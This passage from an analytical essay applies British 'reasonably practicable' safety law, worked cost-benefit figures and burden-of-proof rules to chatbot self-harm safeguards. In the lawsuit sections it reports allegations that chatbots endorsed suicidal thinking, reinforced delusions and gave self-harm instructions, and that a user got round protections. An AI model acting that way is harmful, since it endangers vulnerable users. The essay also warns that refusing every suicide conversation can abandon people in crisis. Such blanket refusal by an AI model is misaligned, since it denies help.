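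In an average week, 15,000 users are at risk. Over a year that makes 780,000 "user-weeks", each of them one person at risk for one week. The safeguard prevents failing replies in 5% of these, or 39,000. The number of deaths it must prevent each year before the provider has to adopt it is

£5 million ÷ (10 × £2 million) = 0.25

That is one death every four years, or one for every 156,000 failing user-weeks avoided. The factor makes a large difference:

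| Disproportion factor | Deaths the safeguard must prevent each year | Failing user-weeks avoided per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 15,600 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 31,200 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 46,800 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 156,000 |

Nobody has measured how many deaths failing replies cause, but an assessor can work out how harmful they would have to be to reach the threshold. The average American suicide rate is about one death per 350,000 person-weeks. If the rate among users at risk is ten times higher, about 1.1 deaths would occur in 39,000 user-weeks even if every reply were good. With a factor of 10, a failing reply would have to raise the person's risk that week by about 22%. With a factor of 1, it would have to more than triple the risk. An assessor could reasonably believe that replies encouraging self-harm raise the risk by 22%, but would struggle to believe that replies that merely miss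 a sign of distress more than triple it.

The assumed suicide rate matters as much as the factor. With a factor of 10, if users at risk were 50 times as likely as the average American to die by suicide, a failing reply would need to raise their risk by only about 4.5% to meet the threshold.

Counting prevented injuries as well as deaths lowers the threshold. If the safeguard prevents 20 serious injuries for every death it prevents, and preventing each injury is valued at £45,600, the benefit per death prevented rises from £2 million to £2.9 million. The provider would then have to adopt the safeguard if it prevented about 0.17 deaths a year.

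A provider that wants to reject the safeguard also has to allow for uncertainty in its estimates. HSE notes that some inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more. Unless the provider has used the most cautious value, HSE does not find the case for rejection compelling if the cost exceeds the limit by less than a factor of three. Suppose the provider's best estimate is that the safeguard would prevent 0.1 deaths a year. The cost is then 25 times the benefit, which looks grossly disproportionate, but it is only two and a half times the limit, within that factor of three. An estimate of 0.05 deaths would put the cost at five times the limit. Even this margin may not be enough, because the estimated harm from a failing reply could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

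#### When the safeguard also does harm

So far the example assumes that the safeguard only helps. Now suppose that its false alarms put people off confiding in the chatbot, and that 7,800 user-weeks of helpful contact are lost each year. If h is the harm of a failing user-week and c is the harm of losing a helpful one, the net benefit is

39,000 × h − 7,800 × c

The net benefit is zero when c is five times h. Above that, the safeguard does more harm than good, and no disproportion factor D can justify it, because D multiplies a negative number. If c is only twice h, the net benefit equals the benefit of avoiding 23,400 failing user-weeks. The provider must then adopt the safeguard if failing replies cause at least one death per 93,600 user-weeks, instead of one per 156,000.

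HSE subtracts a transferred risk in this way only if it comes from the same hazard. The company must treat a risk from a different hazard as a separate problem and reduce it as far as reasonably practicable. HSE's example is a screen that protects passers-by from objects falling off scaffolding but puts the workers who install it at risk of falling. An alert that tells an abusive parent about a teenager's distress is similar, because violence at home is a different hazard from the conversation. The provider should first make the alerts safer, and should not send them if the remaining danger is greater than the danger they prevent.

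### What counts as sacrifice

Money is the simplest cost to count. HSE accepts the cost of installing, running and maintaining a safeguard, and of training staff. ORR adds financing costs and an allowance for the tendency to underestimate project costs. The provider can count only what the safeguard needs, so it can't reject the safeguard because a deluxe version would be too expensive.

A provider must also spread one-off costs over the safeguard's useful life. If the £5 million in the example were a single payment for a system that lasted five years, the cost would be about £1 million a year, and the threshold would fall to 0.05 deaths. But a detector built for one model may need replacing when the next model arrives, so the provider should not assume a long life without evidence.

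Any savings reduce the sacrifice, so if the safeguard also avoids £1 million a year in expected legal costs, its net cost is £4 million and the threshold falls to 0.2 deaths. Rushton and Finch (2018) observe in *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration* that spending a regulator demanded for humane reasons often turns out to have been good business.

#### Delay

Delay counts because Asquith included time, but its cost is easy to exaggerate. HSE distinguishes lost production from postponed production. Oil left in the ground while engineers work on a platform is still there afterwards, so the company can count little more than the interest on the postponed income and some extra operating costs.

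Suppose a month of extra safety testing postpones £10 million of profit from a new model. At 3.5% a year, the delay costs the provider about £29,000 in interest. Losing customers to a rival during that month would also count as a loss, but the provider would need evidence that they left because of the delay. HSE expects companies to fit safety work into planned shutdowns where they can. A chatbot provider could similarly include a change to the model in its next scheduled release.

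#### Lost engagement

If users spend less time with a safer chatbot, the provider may earn less. ONR allows lost profit to count as part of the sacrifice, and HSE allows lost efficiency to count when a new guard makes a machine less efficient. A provider can therefore argue that lost subscriptions count too.

There is a good argument against counting all the lost revenue as a cost of the safeguard. A break reminder is supposed to shorten very long sessions, so some of the lost revenue comes directly from reducing the risk. If companies could count the profit they make from users' dependence, the company with the most addictive chatbot would have the strongest excuse for leaving out the safeguard. British regulators have not addressed this point. An assessor could count the profit lost from users who are not at risk and leave out the profit from the behaviour the safeguard is meant to stop.

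In either case the figure should be profit rather than income, because a shorter session saves computing costs. For a user who pays nothing, these savings may be larger than the lost income.

#### Privacy and other users' benefits

Safeguards often burden people other than the provider. A chatbot may refuse to write a scene for a novelist, and an adult may dislike having a stranger read a private conversation. British guidance leaves these burdens out of the sacrifice because it counts only what the duty holder bears. ORR excludes inconvenience to passengers for this reason, though it includes any compensation that a rail company has to pay them.

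This seems harsh, but users' interests still affect the judgement in other ways. If losing privacy makes people hide their suicidal thoughts, the resulting harm reduces B. If it makes them cancel their subscriptions, the lost profit may increase C. Data protection law can also rule out a safeguard, regardless of how B and C compare. A provider should record the effects on users even when the formula leaves them out, because a safeguard that many people hate is likely to fail in practice.

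### Whether the provider's wealth matters

HSE ignores what a company can afford because it wants all companies to compete under the same rules. This also means an assessor can't demand a safeguard merely because a provider has billions to spend. ORR adds that a company may choose to exceed the standard for commercial reasons without changing what is reasonably practicable for the activity.

ONR accepts that a lack of means, or the need to put one safety measure before another, can sometimes count towards the "time" or "trouble" a measure takes. A start-up with two engineers might therefore be allowed longer to build a detector, but a shortage of money would not justify leaving it out permanently.

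The number of users matters because it determines how much risk the safeguard removes. For a companion chatbot with 100,000 weekly users and the same share at risk, the safeguard in the example would prevent only 390 failing user-weeks a year. At £5 million, the provider would have to adopt it only if failing replies caused at least one death per 1,560 such user-weeks, which is hard to believe. But if the provider could rent a similar detector for £50,000 a year, the threshold would return to one per 156,000. Small companies should therefore look for cheaper versions before they reject a safeguard, especially since other firms already sell or give away some of the tools.

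ORR assesses whether a precaution's cost is disproportionate at the level of the activity that could cause the harm. If a precaution is worth its cost on one machine, a company must take it there, even if it owns hundreds of similar machines. Likewise, a company with several chatbots can't avoid a safeguard by adding up the cost for all of them. It should assess its companion chatbot separately from its coding assistant.

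### Using the calculation to remove a safeguard

Safety engineers use the term "reverse ALARP" for an argument that a company can remove an existing safeguard because the risk it controls is too small to justify the cost. *Guidelines on Risk Related Decision Making* (2022), from the offshore oil and gas industry body OGUK, has a section on avoiding this argument.

HSE allows a company to relax its controls when circumstances change, provided the company still reduces the risk as far as reasonably practicable. In its guidance for major-hazard inspectors, HSE calls relaxation exceptional and gives examples such as new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, or a large fall in the number of people at risk. ORR also accepts removing a safeguard when another measure now controls the risk, or when the cost of keeping the safeguard is clearly grossly disproportionate.

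Removing a safeguard is usually harder to justify than never having built it, because the construction cost is already spent. Suppose a provider spent £5 million building a detector that costs £200,000 a year to run. Only the running cost counts when deciding whether to remove it. With a factor of 10, the provider must keep the detector if it prevents at least 0.01 deaths a year.

#### OpenAI's announcement in October 2025

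On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. He wrote that OpenAI had since reduced the serious risks and had new tools, so it could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". He promised a version that could behave more like GPT-4o, and erotica for verified adults from December. The next day he said that OpenAI was not loosening any policies related to mental health.

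Altman claimed that other measures now controlled the risk, and British regulators accept this form of argument. Users' lost enjoyment would not by itself count as a sacrifice, although the resulting loss of subscriptions might.

New safeguards do not automatically make old ones unnecessary. HSE expects a company to adopt every reasonably practicable combination of measures. Suppose the restrictions prevented one death a year before OpenAI had the new tools, and the tools alone now prevent 80% of those deaths. The restrictions still prevent the other 0.2 deaths a year. At £2 million a death and a factor of 10, OpenAI could remove them only if keeping them cost more than £4 million a year, compared with £20 million before the new tools. The tools make removal easier to justify, but OpenAI would still have to show what the restrictions cost.

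Two weeks later, OpenAI published an estimate that substandard self-harm replies had fallen by 65%. This supports the claim that the new model was safer than the old one, but an assessor would need a comparison of the new model with and without the restrictions, which the estimate does not provide. Scores for crisis replies also do not measure whether a warmer personality makes people more dependent on the chatbot.

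OpenAI might have had a better argument if the restrictions had made ChatGPT so cold that people in distress stopped talking to it. Relaxing them could then have lowered the risk, and there would have been no need to weigh cost. The company could have tested this by comparing how often users came back after restricted and relaxed replies, with a clinician checking that the relaxed replies were safe. Altman's second post also narrows the issue, since restrictions on erotica for adults may have prevented little self-harm. An assessor would need a list of the restrictions OpenAI lifted, with the reason for each.

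### Objections to the method

#### The factors are vague

Two competent assessors can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence if one uses a factor of 2 and the other uses 10. HSE's examples also show that intuition can be unreliable. Its primer treats £1 million as obviously worth spending to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. If that explosion were as unlikely as the one in HSE's checklist, with injuries in the same proportion to deaths, the spending limit would be only about £700,000.

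Critics in the nuclear industry say that the vagueness makes companies spend too much. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the government set up to review nuclear regulation, said in its interim report (2025) that the way people interpret "reasonably practicable" encourages risk aversion and adds cost and delay. Its final report proposed replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers promised instead to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for nuclear employers while maintaining the level of protection. They planned to consult by summer 2026 and finalise any change by the end of the year. The definition would not bind a chatbot provider, but the provider's lawyers would cite it.

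Rushton and Finch say that people should use judgement to make these decisions rather than mechanically apply a formula, and that a decision is too sensitive if a small change in interest rates reverses it. HSE also suggests looking at the factor others have used for similar hazards. In practice, the vagueness of the factor matters only when the cost is between about one and ten times the benefit. A crisis banner that costs almost nothing passes with any factor, and a clinician for every conversation fails with any factor. Staff who review flagged conversations may well fall in between, so an assessor should show the result for them at several factors.

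#### The method puts a price on life

Many people find it offensive to compare a teenager's death with a software budget. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* says that using evidence-based values makes decisions more consistent, and expects this to increase protection in some areas and reduce it in others where the benefits don't justify the cost. A company that refuses to use a number still weighs safety against money whenever it decides how many reviewers to hire, and outsiders then find it harder to see whether it has undervalued its users.

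That reply works for the general method, but suicide raises a further difficulty because the values come largely from research on accidents, where people want to avoid the death in question. A provider should not spend less to protect a suicidal person on the grounds that they may value their own safety less. Public bodies apply the same average value to everyone, without asking whether a particular victim drove recklessly or enjoyed life. Suicidal crises also often pass, so a person's wishes at the worst moment are a poor measure of what their life is worth to them.

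#### The probabilities are invented

The strongest objection is that the numbers may be unreliable. In *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP*, Miller (2019) distinguishes statistics, which come from large representative samples, from prediction, which he calls guesswork. Car crashes happen often enough to produce statistics, but major industrial accidents do not. He cites the murder trials of Sally Clark in England and Lucia de Berk in the Netherlands, in which expert witnesses gave probabilities that were wrong by nine and ten orders of magnitude, and nobody noticed for years. He doubts that a court would admit engineers' complex calculations and thinks companies should rely on a well-reasoned argument instead.

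Much of this applies to chatbots. A provider can collect statistics on how often its chatbot fails, but it has to predict the number of deaths per failing reply. Miller also criticises models that multiply probabilities as if they were independent, and calculating a chatbot's chain of risk can involve the same error. Suppose half the users at risk get failing replies 2% of the time and suffer one unit of harm from each, while the other half get them 18% of the time and suffer nine units. Multiplying the average failure rate of 10% by the average harm of five units gives 0.5 units per user. The true figure is 0.82, because the users who get the most failing replies are also harmed most by each one. The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, in which more severely ill people reported more bad replies, suggests that this pattern could occur among real users.

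HSE and ONR, the regulators, accept part of the criticism. Both say that a cost-benefit calculation can't be the only argument, and ONR regards the judgement as mainly qualitative. But an assessor who uses no numbers still has to decide whether £5 million is too much, and even a well-reasoned argument will rely on an unstated guess about how much harm the money would prevent. The worked example calculates how large the missing probability would have to be to justify the spending, instead of inventing a value for it. People can then argue about whether one death per 156,000 failing user-weeks is believable, which is easier than estimating the figure from scratch.

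Another approach is to include the uncertainty in the calculation. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) does this for an AI model that checks X-ray images of welds for defects. The team, which included HSE staff, tested the model on 246 images and calculated a range of plausible error rates instead of a single figure. They then compared the expected costs of human inspection, full automation and a hybrid in which a person checked any weld the model classified as having one of the two more serious types of defect. The best choice depended on how common defects were. If every defect was a crack, for example, the hybrid was preferable only when more than 87.2% of the welds were sound.

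A provider could use the same method to decide which flagged conversations its staff should read. But the researchers knew the true condition of every weld in the test and could put a cost on a missed crack. Nobody has a set of chatbot conversations labelled with what would have happened if the reply had been different.

The method can still show whether better evidence is worth paying for. For the £5 million safeguard, we can make the further assumption that failing replies are equally likely to cause one death per 50,000 user-weeks or one per 500,000. In the first case, the safeguard prevents 0.78 deaths a year, a benefit of £15.6 million after weighting by the factor of 10. In the second, it prevents 0.078 deaths a year, a weighted benefit of £1.56 million. The average is about £8.6 million, which is more than the cost, so the provider should adopt the safeguard now. If a study could reveal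 which case was true, the provider would have an even chance of learning that it could stop and avoid a weighted loss of £3.4 million a year. The study would therefore be worth up to about £1.7 million for each year that the provider would otherwise keep paying for the safeguard.

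## Settle who has to prove adequacy, and with what evidence

Since nobody knows how many deaths a given safeguard would prevent, a case can depend on who has the burden of proof. That phrase covers several obligations, and a provider can have one without the others.

A party with the legal burden has to persuade the court, and loses the issue if it doesn't. A party with the evidential burden only has to produce enough evidence for the court to consider the issue, and the other side may then have to disprove it. A company may also have to demonstrate safety to a regulator before anything has gone wrong or anyone has accused it of an offence.

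### Why British law puts the burden on the accused

If HSE prosecuted a chatbot provider under section 3 of the 1974 Act, it would first have to prove that the provider owed users a duty and exposed them to a risk. It would not have to identify specific breaches, according to the law-report summary *R v Chargot (trading as Contract Services) and others* (2008). Under section 40, the provider would then have to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. HSE's *Proving the offence* explains that this is a legal burden, which the provider meets by showing that its account is more likely than not to be true.

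This departs from the usual rule that a jury acquits if it has a reasonable doubt. The owner of a plant hire firm challenged it in R v Davies (2002), after a reversing digger crushed a subcontractor. The Court of Appeal admitted that a jury could convict under section 40 without being sure that the accused could have done more, but upheld the rule. A later judgment, the Court of Appeal's *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021), summarises its reasons:

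- people who choose to run a regulated business accept the controls that come with it;
- the prosecution still has to prove the duty and the exposure to risk;
- the accused knows the facts that would support its defence;
- if the prosecution had to disprove the defence, the trial would focus on what the regulator thought the accused should have done, and in complicated cases only the accused might have the expertise;
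- the accused did not face prison.

Some of these reasons fit a chatbot provider better than others. The provider knows its costs, its test results and the ideas its engineers turned down, all of which an inspector would struggle to reconstruct. But it does not know how much a failing reply raises a user's risk. Section 40 would require the accused to prove this, though it is hardly better placed than the prosecution to find out.

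The last reason no longer holds for individuals, because in 2008 Parliament introduced prison sentences of up to two years. In Chargot, decided that December, Lord Hope still found the burden proportionate. *Don't mention rights* (2008), a legal blog post, quotes his comparison with two earlier cases. It is unfair to make someone carrying drugs prove their innocence, because they may have no idea what is in the bag. Lord Hope thought employers were more like a trader in branded goods, who can reasonably be expected to check where the goods came from.

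AH Ltd, a nursing home company, tried to reopen the question of who must prove practicability after a resident died of burns from a scalding bath. Its barrister argued that practicability is part of the offence, so the prosecution should prove it. He added that HSE has ample powers to investigate and that expert witnesses already testify about practicable measures in almost every such trial. He also pointed out that prosecutors have to prove dangerous driving in full, although road accidents injure about 160,000 people a year. The court refused permission to appeal, mainly because it was bound by Lord Hope's approval of Davies. The arguments may be good, but only the Supreme Court or Parliament could now act on them.

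Although the burden of proof is on the accused, HSE advises its prosecutors to present evidence of practicable measures as part of their own case, since they may not get another chance. A chatbot provider would therefore probably face an expert witness with a list of safeguards it could have used. No court has tested such a list for suicide risk. The Essex hospital trust pleaded guilty, so it never had to try to meet the burden.

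### Why Australia puts it on the prosecution

Under Australia's model work safety law, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused failed to do what was reasonably practicable. When a government-appointed panel considered the question in 2008, New South Wales and Queensland were the only Australian jurisdictions that put a burden of proof on the accused. The panel's report, DEWR's *National Review into Model Occupational Health and Safety Laws* (2008), found that unions strongly supported this reverse burden and almost all employers who expressed a view strongly opposed it.

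The panel accepted that a company knows most about its own costs and options. But it thought this argument underrated inspectors' powers to obtain information, and it was also recommending heavier penalties, including prison. It looked for evidence that the reverse burden had improved compliance or safety in the two states that used it, but could not identify any difference. Ministers later agreed to the panel's recommendation, according to WRMC, their joint council on workplace relations.

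The panel did not expect the choice to matter in every trial. It quoted Chugg v Pacific Dunlop (1990), in which the High Court said that an inspector may know more than an employer about hazards and remedies across an industry, and that identifying the cause of a risk may, as a matter of common sense, identify the remedy. If the employer then offers no evidence about cost or suitability, the inference against it grows stronger. An Australian chatbot provider that had no crisis referral and offered no explanation would be in much the same position as a British one.

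The burden of proof matters more when the provider has a plausible explanation. In the High Court of Australia's *Baiada Poultry Pty Ltd v The Queen* (2012), a poultry company had hired contractors to catch and load chickens. One of them, who had no forklift licence, moved a crate module, and another module fell and killed a driver. The High Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury that the prosecution had to prove that hiring apparently skilled contractors was not enough. A company that rents a model and its crisis detector from a specialist could make a similar argument. In Australia the prosecution would have to disprove it, whereas in Britain the company would have to prove that relying on the specialist was enough.

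Australia's online safety codes are enforced through civil penalties, so eSafety would have to meet only the civil standard of proof, which is lower than the criminal one. Federal law on civil penalties generally places an evidential burden on a company that relies on an exception or qualification. A provider that says age checks were not reasonably practicable may therefore have to produce some evidence before eSafety has to disprove that claim.

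### Showing safety before anything goes wrong

In 1988 an explosion and fire on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that operators write a safety case, a document explaining why each installation was safe enough. HSE must now accept the safety case before an operator can run an installation. Large chemical sites in Britain must similarly submit a safety report. HSE guidance, since withdrawn, required the operator to show that the cost of any measure it left out was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, and to show this in more detail where the risk was higher.

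Chatbots generally do not need a regulator's acceptance before launch, unless they are products such as medical devices. Australia's online codes provide some of the same scrutiny. eSafety can ask a provider which measures it found impracticable, and can require it to report the steps it has taken, why they were appropriate, and how many complaints it received about breaches of the code. The provider of a stand-alone chatbot does not have to send a compliance report every year, but must submit one within two months if eSafety asks. A provider that never recorded its reasons would have to reconstruct them in that time. If the report lacks detail, eSafety can open an investigation.

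### Civil claims in America and Europe

In an American negligence case, the claimant has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The claimant starts with little of the evidence but can demand documents once the case is under way.

California also lets people sue over a defective design without proving carelessness. In *Barker v Lull Engineering* (1978), falling timber seriously injured a worker who had jumped out of a high-lift loader when its load began to shift on sloping ground. The California Supreme Court held that a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. A design is also defective if the claimant proves that it caused the injury and the manufacturer fails to prove that its benefits outweigh its risks.

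The court put that burden on the manufacturer because the manufacturer usually has the evidence about feasibility and cost. The jury can consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and how it would have disadvantaged the product and its users. Under this test, a companion chatbot's provider might have to justify the chatbot's clingy personality. The test weighs risks and benefits equally, as the Hand formula does, so the provider would not have to show gross disproportion. The provider could also count users' enjoyment of the product, which British guidance leaves out of the sacrifice.

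However, the claimant still has to prove causation first. For a suicide, that is often the hardest part, and Barker does not shift it.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, goes further. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. Covered harm includes death and medically recognised damage to psychological health. A chatbot launched earlier may also be covered after a major update, because a recital treats a substantially modified product as newly marketed.

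The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. But if the claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes a defect if the provider does not comply, or if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions.

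These rules differ most when the evidence is weak:

| Rule | What has to be proved, and by whom | Who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Section 40, Britain | The accused proves that no more was reasonably practicable | The provider |
| Model work safety law, Australia | The prosecution proves beyond reasonable doubt that more was reasonably practicable | The prosecution |
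| Negligence, United States | The claimant proves lack of care and causation | The claimant |
| Barker's second test, California | The claimant proves causation, then the manufacturer justifies the design | The claimant on causation, the provider on design |
| New product liability directive, EU | The claimant proves defect, damage and causation, with help from presumptions | The claimant, unless a presumption applies |

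Suppose a court thinks there is a 70% chance that a further safeguard was reasonably practicable. The provider would lose under section 40, and an American claimant would probably prove a lack of care. An Australian criminal court would acquit, because a 30% chance of innocence is a reasonable doubt. At 50%, the provider would lose on this issue only under section 40.

### The suits against OpenAI and Character.AI

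In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thinking and told people how to harm themselves. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists cases from San Francisco and Los Angeles. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that others came from Alameda and San Diego. One San Francisco court now manages all the cases before trial, but each plaintiff still has to prove what happened in their own case.

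The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that the motion for coordination discussed eight of the cases, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law announced three more suits, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old boy. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers another suit, in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. None of these cases appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

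In the best-known complaint, the family of 16-year-old Adam Raine names safeguards that they say OpenAI could have used. They allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, yet nobody intervened. They also allege that ChatGPT could refuse requests for copyrighted text, so it could have refused these conversations too. The family asked the court to order age checks, parental controls and the automatic ending of conversations about self-harm.

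OpenAI launched parental controls about a month after the family sued. In California, a plaintiff generally can't use a later improvement to prove negligence, but the state's Supreme Court has allowed such evidence in claims over defective products. The family could try to use the launch to show that parental controls were feasible earlier. Automatically ending the conversation is harder to justify as a safer design. It is technically easy, but clinicians worry that it abandons people in a crisis. Under Barker, a manufacturer can raise this kind of disadvantage.

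Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to CBS News. State consumer protection laws often let an attorney general win by proving that a company misled the public, without proving that its product caused a particular death. In such a case, internal test results would matter mainly as evidence of what the company knew when it advertised the product.

Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' cases, so no jury decided whether its design was defective. A settlement with families does not stop a state from pursuing its own claim, and Kentucky's attorney general sued the company the same month.

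### Misuse, prior illness and free speech

In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and blamed misuse, saying he had broken its terms by using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and by getting round its protections. A court could reduce damages or reject a claim because of how a person used a product. But manufacturers are generally expected to plan for foreseeable misuse, and teenagers have long ignored age limits and presented dangerous questions as fiction. A provider whose own tests include these tricks can hardly call them unforeseeable. The defence is stronger if a user found a new method that a competent team would have missed.

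OpenAI also said that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Those referrals are relevant, but their number does not show whether the other replies were safe. Earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to prove that the chatbot caused a death, because the person might have died anyway. They may also make the danger easier to foresee, if the user described them in the chat. American courts generally hold a defendant responsible for making an existing condition worse, but not for the condition itself.

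*Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a plaintiff with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide. Tech Justice Law, by contrast, says that Mathias Habib had no history of mental illness and that police found no emotional or family cause. His family's lawyers can use that to argue causation, but OpenAI can reply that it had less warning.

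Free speech is the defence with the widest consequences. In a case over the death of a 14-year-old in Florida, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's output and its users' right to receive it. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech. She let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its characters' messages. The case later settled, so no appeal court reviewed her ruling.

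Her distinction would help a claim about missing age checks or a detector whose alerts nobody acted on. It helps less when the alleged defect is the model's habit of agreeing with users who feel hopeless, because the design is hard to separate from the model's words. A provider should not treat the First Amendment as a reason to leave out safeguards, since it can adopt them voluntarily whatever a court would order.

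Since January 2026, California has also barred companies that develop or use an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

### Who ought to carry the burden

Providers choose the design and hold most of the evidence. A bereaved family may find the conversations on a phone, but not the self-harm detector's scores, the test results or any memo in which an engineer proposed a fix. Even with the complete transcript, the family can't tell whether a harmful reply was a rare error or one that thousands of people received.

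The burden of proof also affects what a company chooses to find out. A provider that never measures its failure rate may be safer in court when the other side has to prove everything, but the missing measurements count against it when it has to prove adequacy itself. This is probably the best argument for putting the burden on providers, although the Australian panel found no difference in safety, which suggests that the effect on behaviour may be small.

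The opposing argument is that a provider can't prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable. There is always another possible safeguard, and section 40 doesn't specify how many the provider has to rule out. A fair court would limit the question to measures that the prosecution raises or that a competent provider would have considered. Even then, the provider would need to show how little a rejected measure would have achieved, and the evidence on that is poor.

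Fear of liability could also make chatbots worse. A court sees the transcript of a conversation that went wrong, but rarely hears from someone who closed the app after a cold refusal and told nobody. A provider that worries only about lawsuits might end every conversation about suicide, because this removes the most visible failures. The title of Techdirt's opinion piece gives a similar warning. Ending every such conversation would be a bad legal defence wherever the court counts the harm of refusing, as both the British approach and Barker allow, but a nervous company may adopt the policy before any court has ruled on it.

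A reasonable compromise would make every provider produce evidence of its tests, costs and rejected safeguards, and let the court or regulator draw conclusions from anything it fails to produce. The prosecution could still bear the legal burden in a criminal trial, especially where a person could go to prison. The provider would then have to give evidence of facts it controls, but would not have to guess how a reply affected a suicide. British law does not currently divide the burden this way, so a provider that might face section 40 has to prepare for the full burden.

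### What a sufficient safety case contains

A safety case for a chatbot begins with a claim narrow enough to test. A provider could claim, for example, that it has reduced self-harm risk so far as is reasonably practicable for adults using version 6 of its companion app in English, whereas "our chatbot is safe" would be too broad. The safety case would then have to exclude children or cover them separately, and it could not rely on tests of version 5.

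The provider should next list the hazards: dangerous information, encouragement, missed signs, growing isolation and the harm that safeguards themselves can do. It should explain which safeguards act on each hazard and what happens if a safeguard fails. HSE's withdrawn guidance described operators of chemical sites identifying all major accidents and then choosing a representative set to study in detail. A provider could do the same with conversations, including an ordinary chat in which the danger emerges slowly.

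The part that most often decides whether the standard is met is the record of rejected safeguards. An entry might look like this, with invented figures:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Safeguard | A clinician reads every flagged conversation within ten minutes |
| Cost | £8 million a year |
| Failing user-weeks avoided | 6,000 a year |
| Greatest harm the provider finds plausible | A failing reply raises the user's suicide risk that week by 50% |
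| Spending limit with a factor of 10 | About £1.7 million a year |
| Decision | Reject, because the cost is 4.7 times the limit |
| Reopen if | The cost falls below about £5.1 million, or new evidence suggests greater harm |

The limit assumes, as in the earlier worked example, that a user at risk is ten times as likely as the average American to die by suicide and that preventing a death is worth £2 million. On those assumptions, about 0.17 deaths would occur in 6,000 user-weeks even with good replies. If failing replies raise the risk by 50%, they add about 0.086 deaths, worth £1.7 million after weighting. The provider reopens the decision at three times the limit because HSE does not find a rejection compelling within that margin. Someone who thinks failing replies could triple the risk can see that the 50% figure is the entry to challenge.

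Such records carry a legal risk in America. In *Grimshaw v Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fatal fire in a Ford Pinto, and criticised Ford for putting off cheap repairs after weighing lives against profits. American lawyers may therefore advise a provider to write nothing down, which would leave it with little evidence to show a British court or eSafety. A provider is better protected if it keeps the record and adopts the cheap safeguards, because Ford's main problem was its decision to put off the repairs.

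#### Tests and incidents

The tests should use the actual app, with its hidden instructions, detectors and memory switched on. They should include long chats, signs of distress spread across ordinary requests, and users who turn down the first referral. The provider should report results per user at risk as well as per reply, and publish the cases where clinicians disagreed. The provider also needs a sample of real conversations, because simulated users are poor at reproducing the private codes that some people invent.

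Incident data shows whether the safeguards work after launch. Dangerous replies should count as incidents even when they caused no known harm, because a provider that counted only deaths would have almost nothing to learn from. For each incident, the provider can record when it first learned of the problem, how many other users the same fault could have reached, and when it fixed the fault. The Essex trust's conduct was so hard to defend because of the long gap between first learning of a problem and fixing it.

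#### Outside review

A provider can easily write a safety case to confirm what it already believes. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". They had treated the document largely as paperwork. A chatbot company whose scores on crisis tests have risen for a year could likewise assume its product is safe and treat the safety case as paperwork.

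Reviewers should look for reasons why the provider's claim to have reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable is false. The review team should include clinicians from outside the provider, people who have lived through suicidal crises, and someone able to examine the software. Reviewers also need the right to publish their disagreements and access to records the provider hasn't selected, because their approval adds little to the provider's own if the provider chooses every conversation they see.

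#### Renewal after a change

Large chemical sites in Britain generally review their safety reports at least every five years, and sooner after a significant change. Five years between reviews is far too long for a chatbot. In OpenAI's long simulated chats, the share of replies that followed its policy fell by 11 percentage points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, so a safety case based on the older model would have been badly out of date after one release.

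The provider should reassess the hazards and the rejected safeguards whenever it introduces a new model, lengthens the chatbot's memory, makes its personality warmer or opens it to a new age group. For a smaller change, such as a new sentence in the system prompt, rerunning the tests may be enough. The provider should keep the previous version available until it has the results, so that it can go back.

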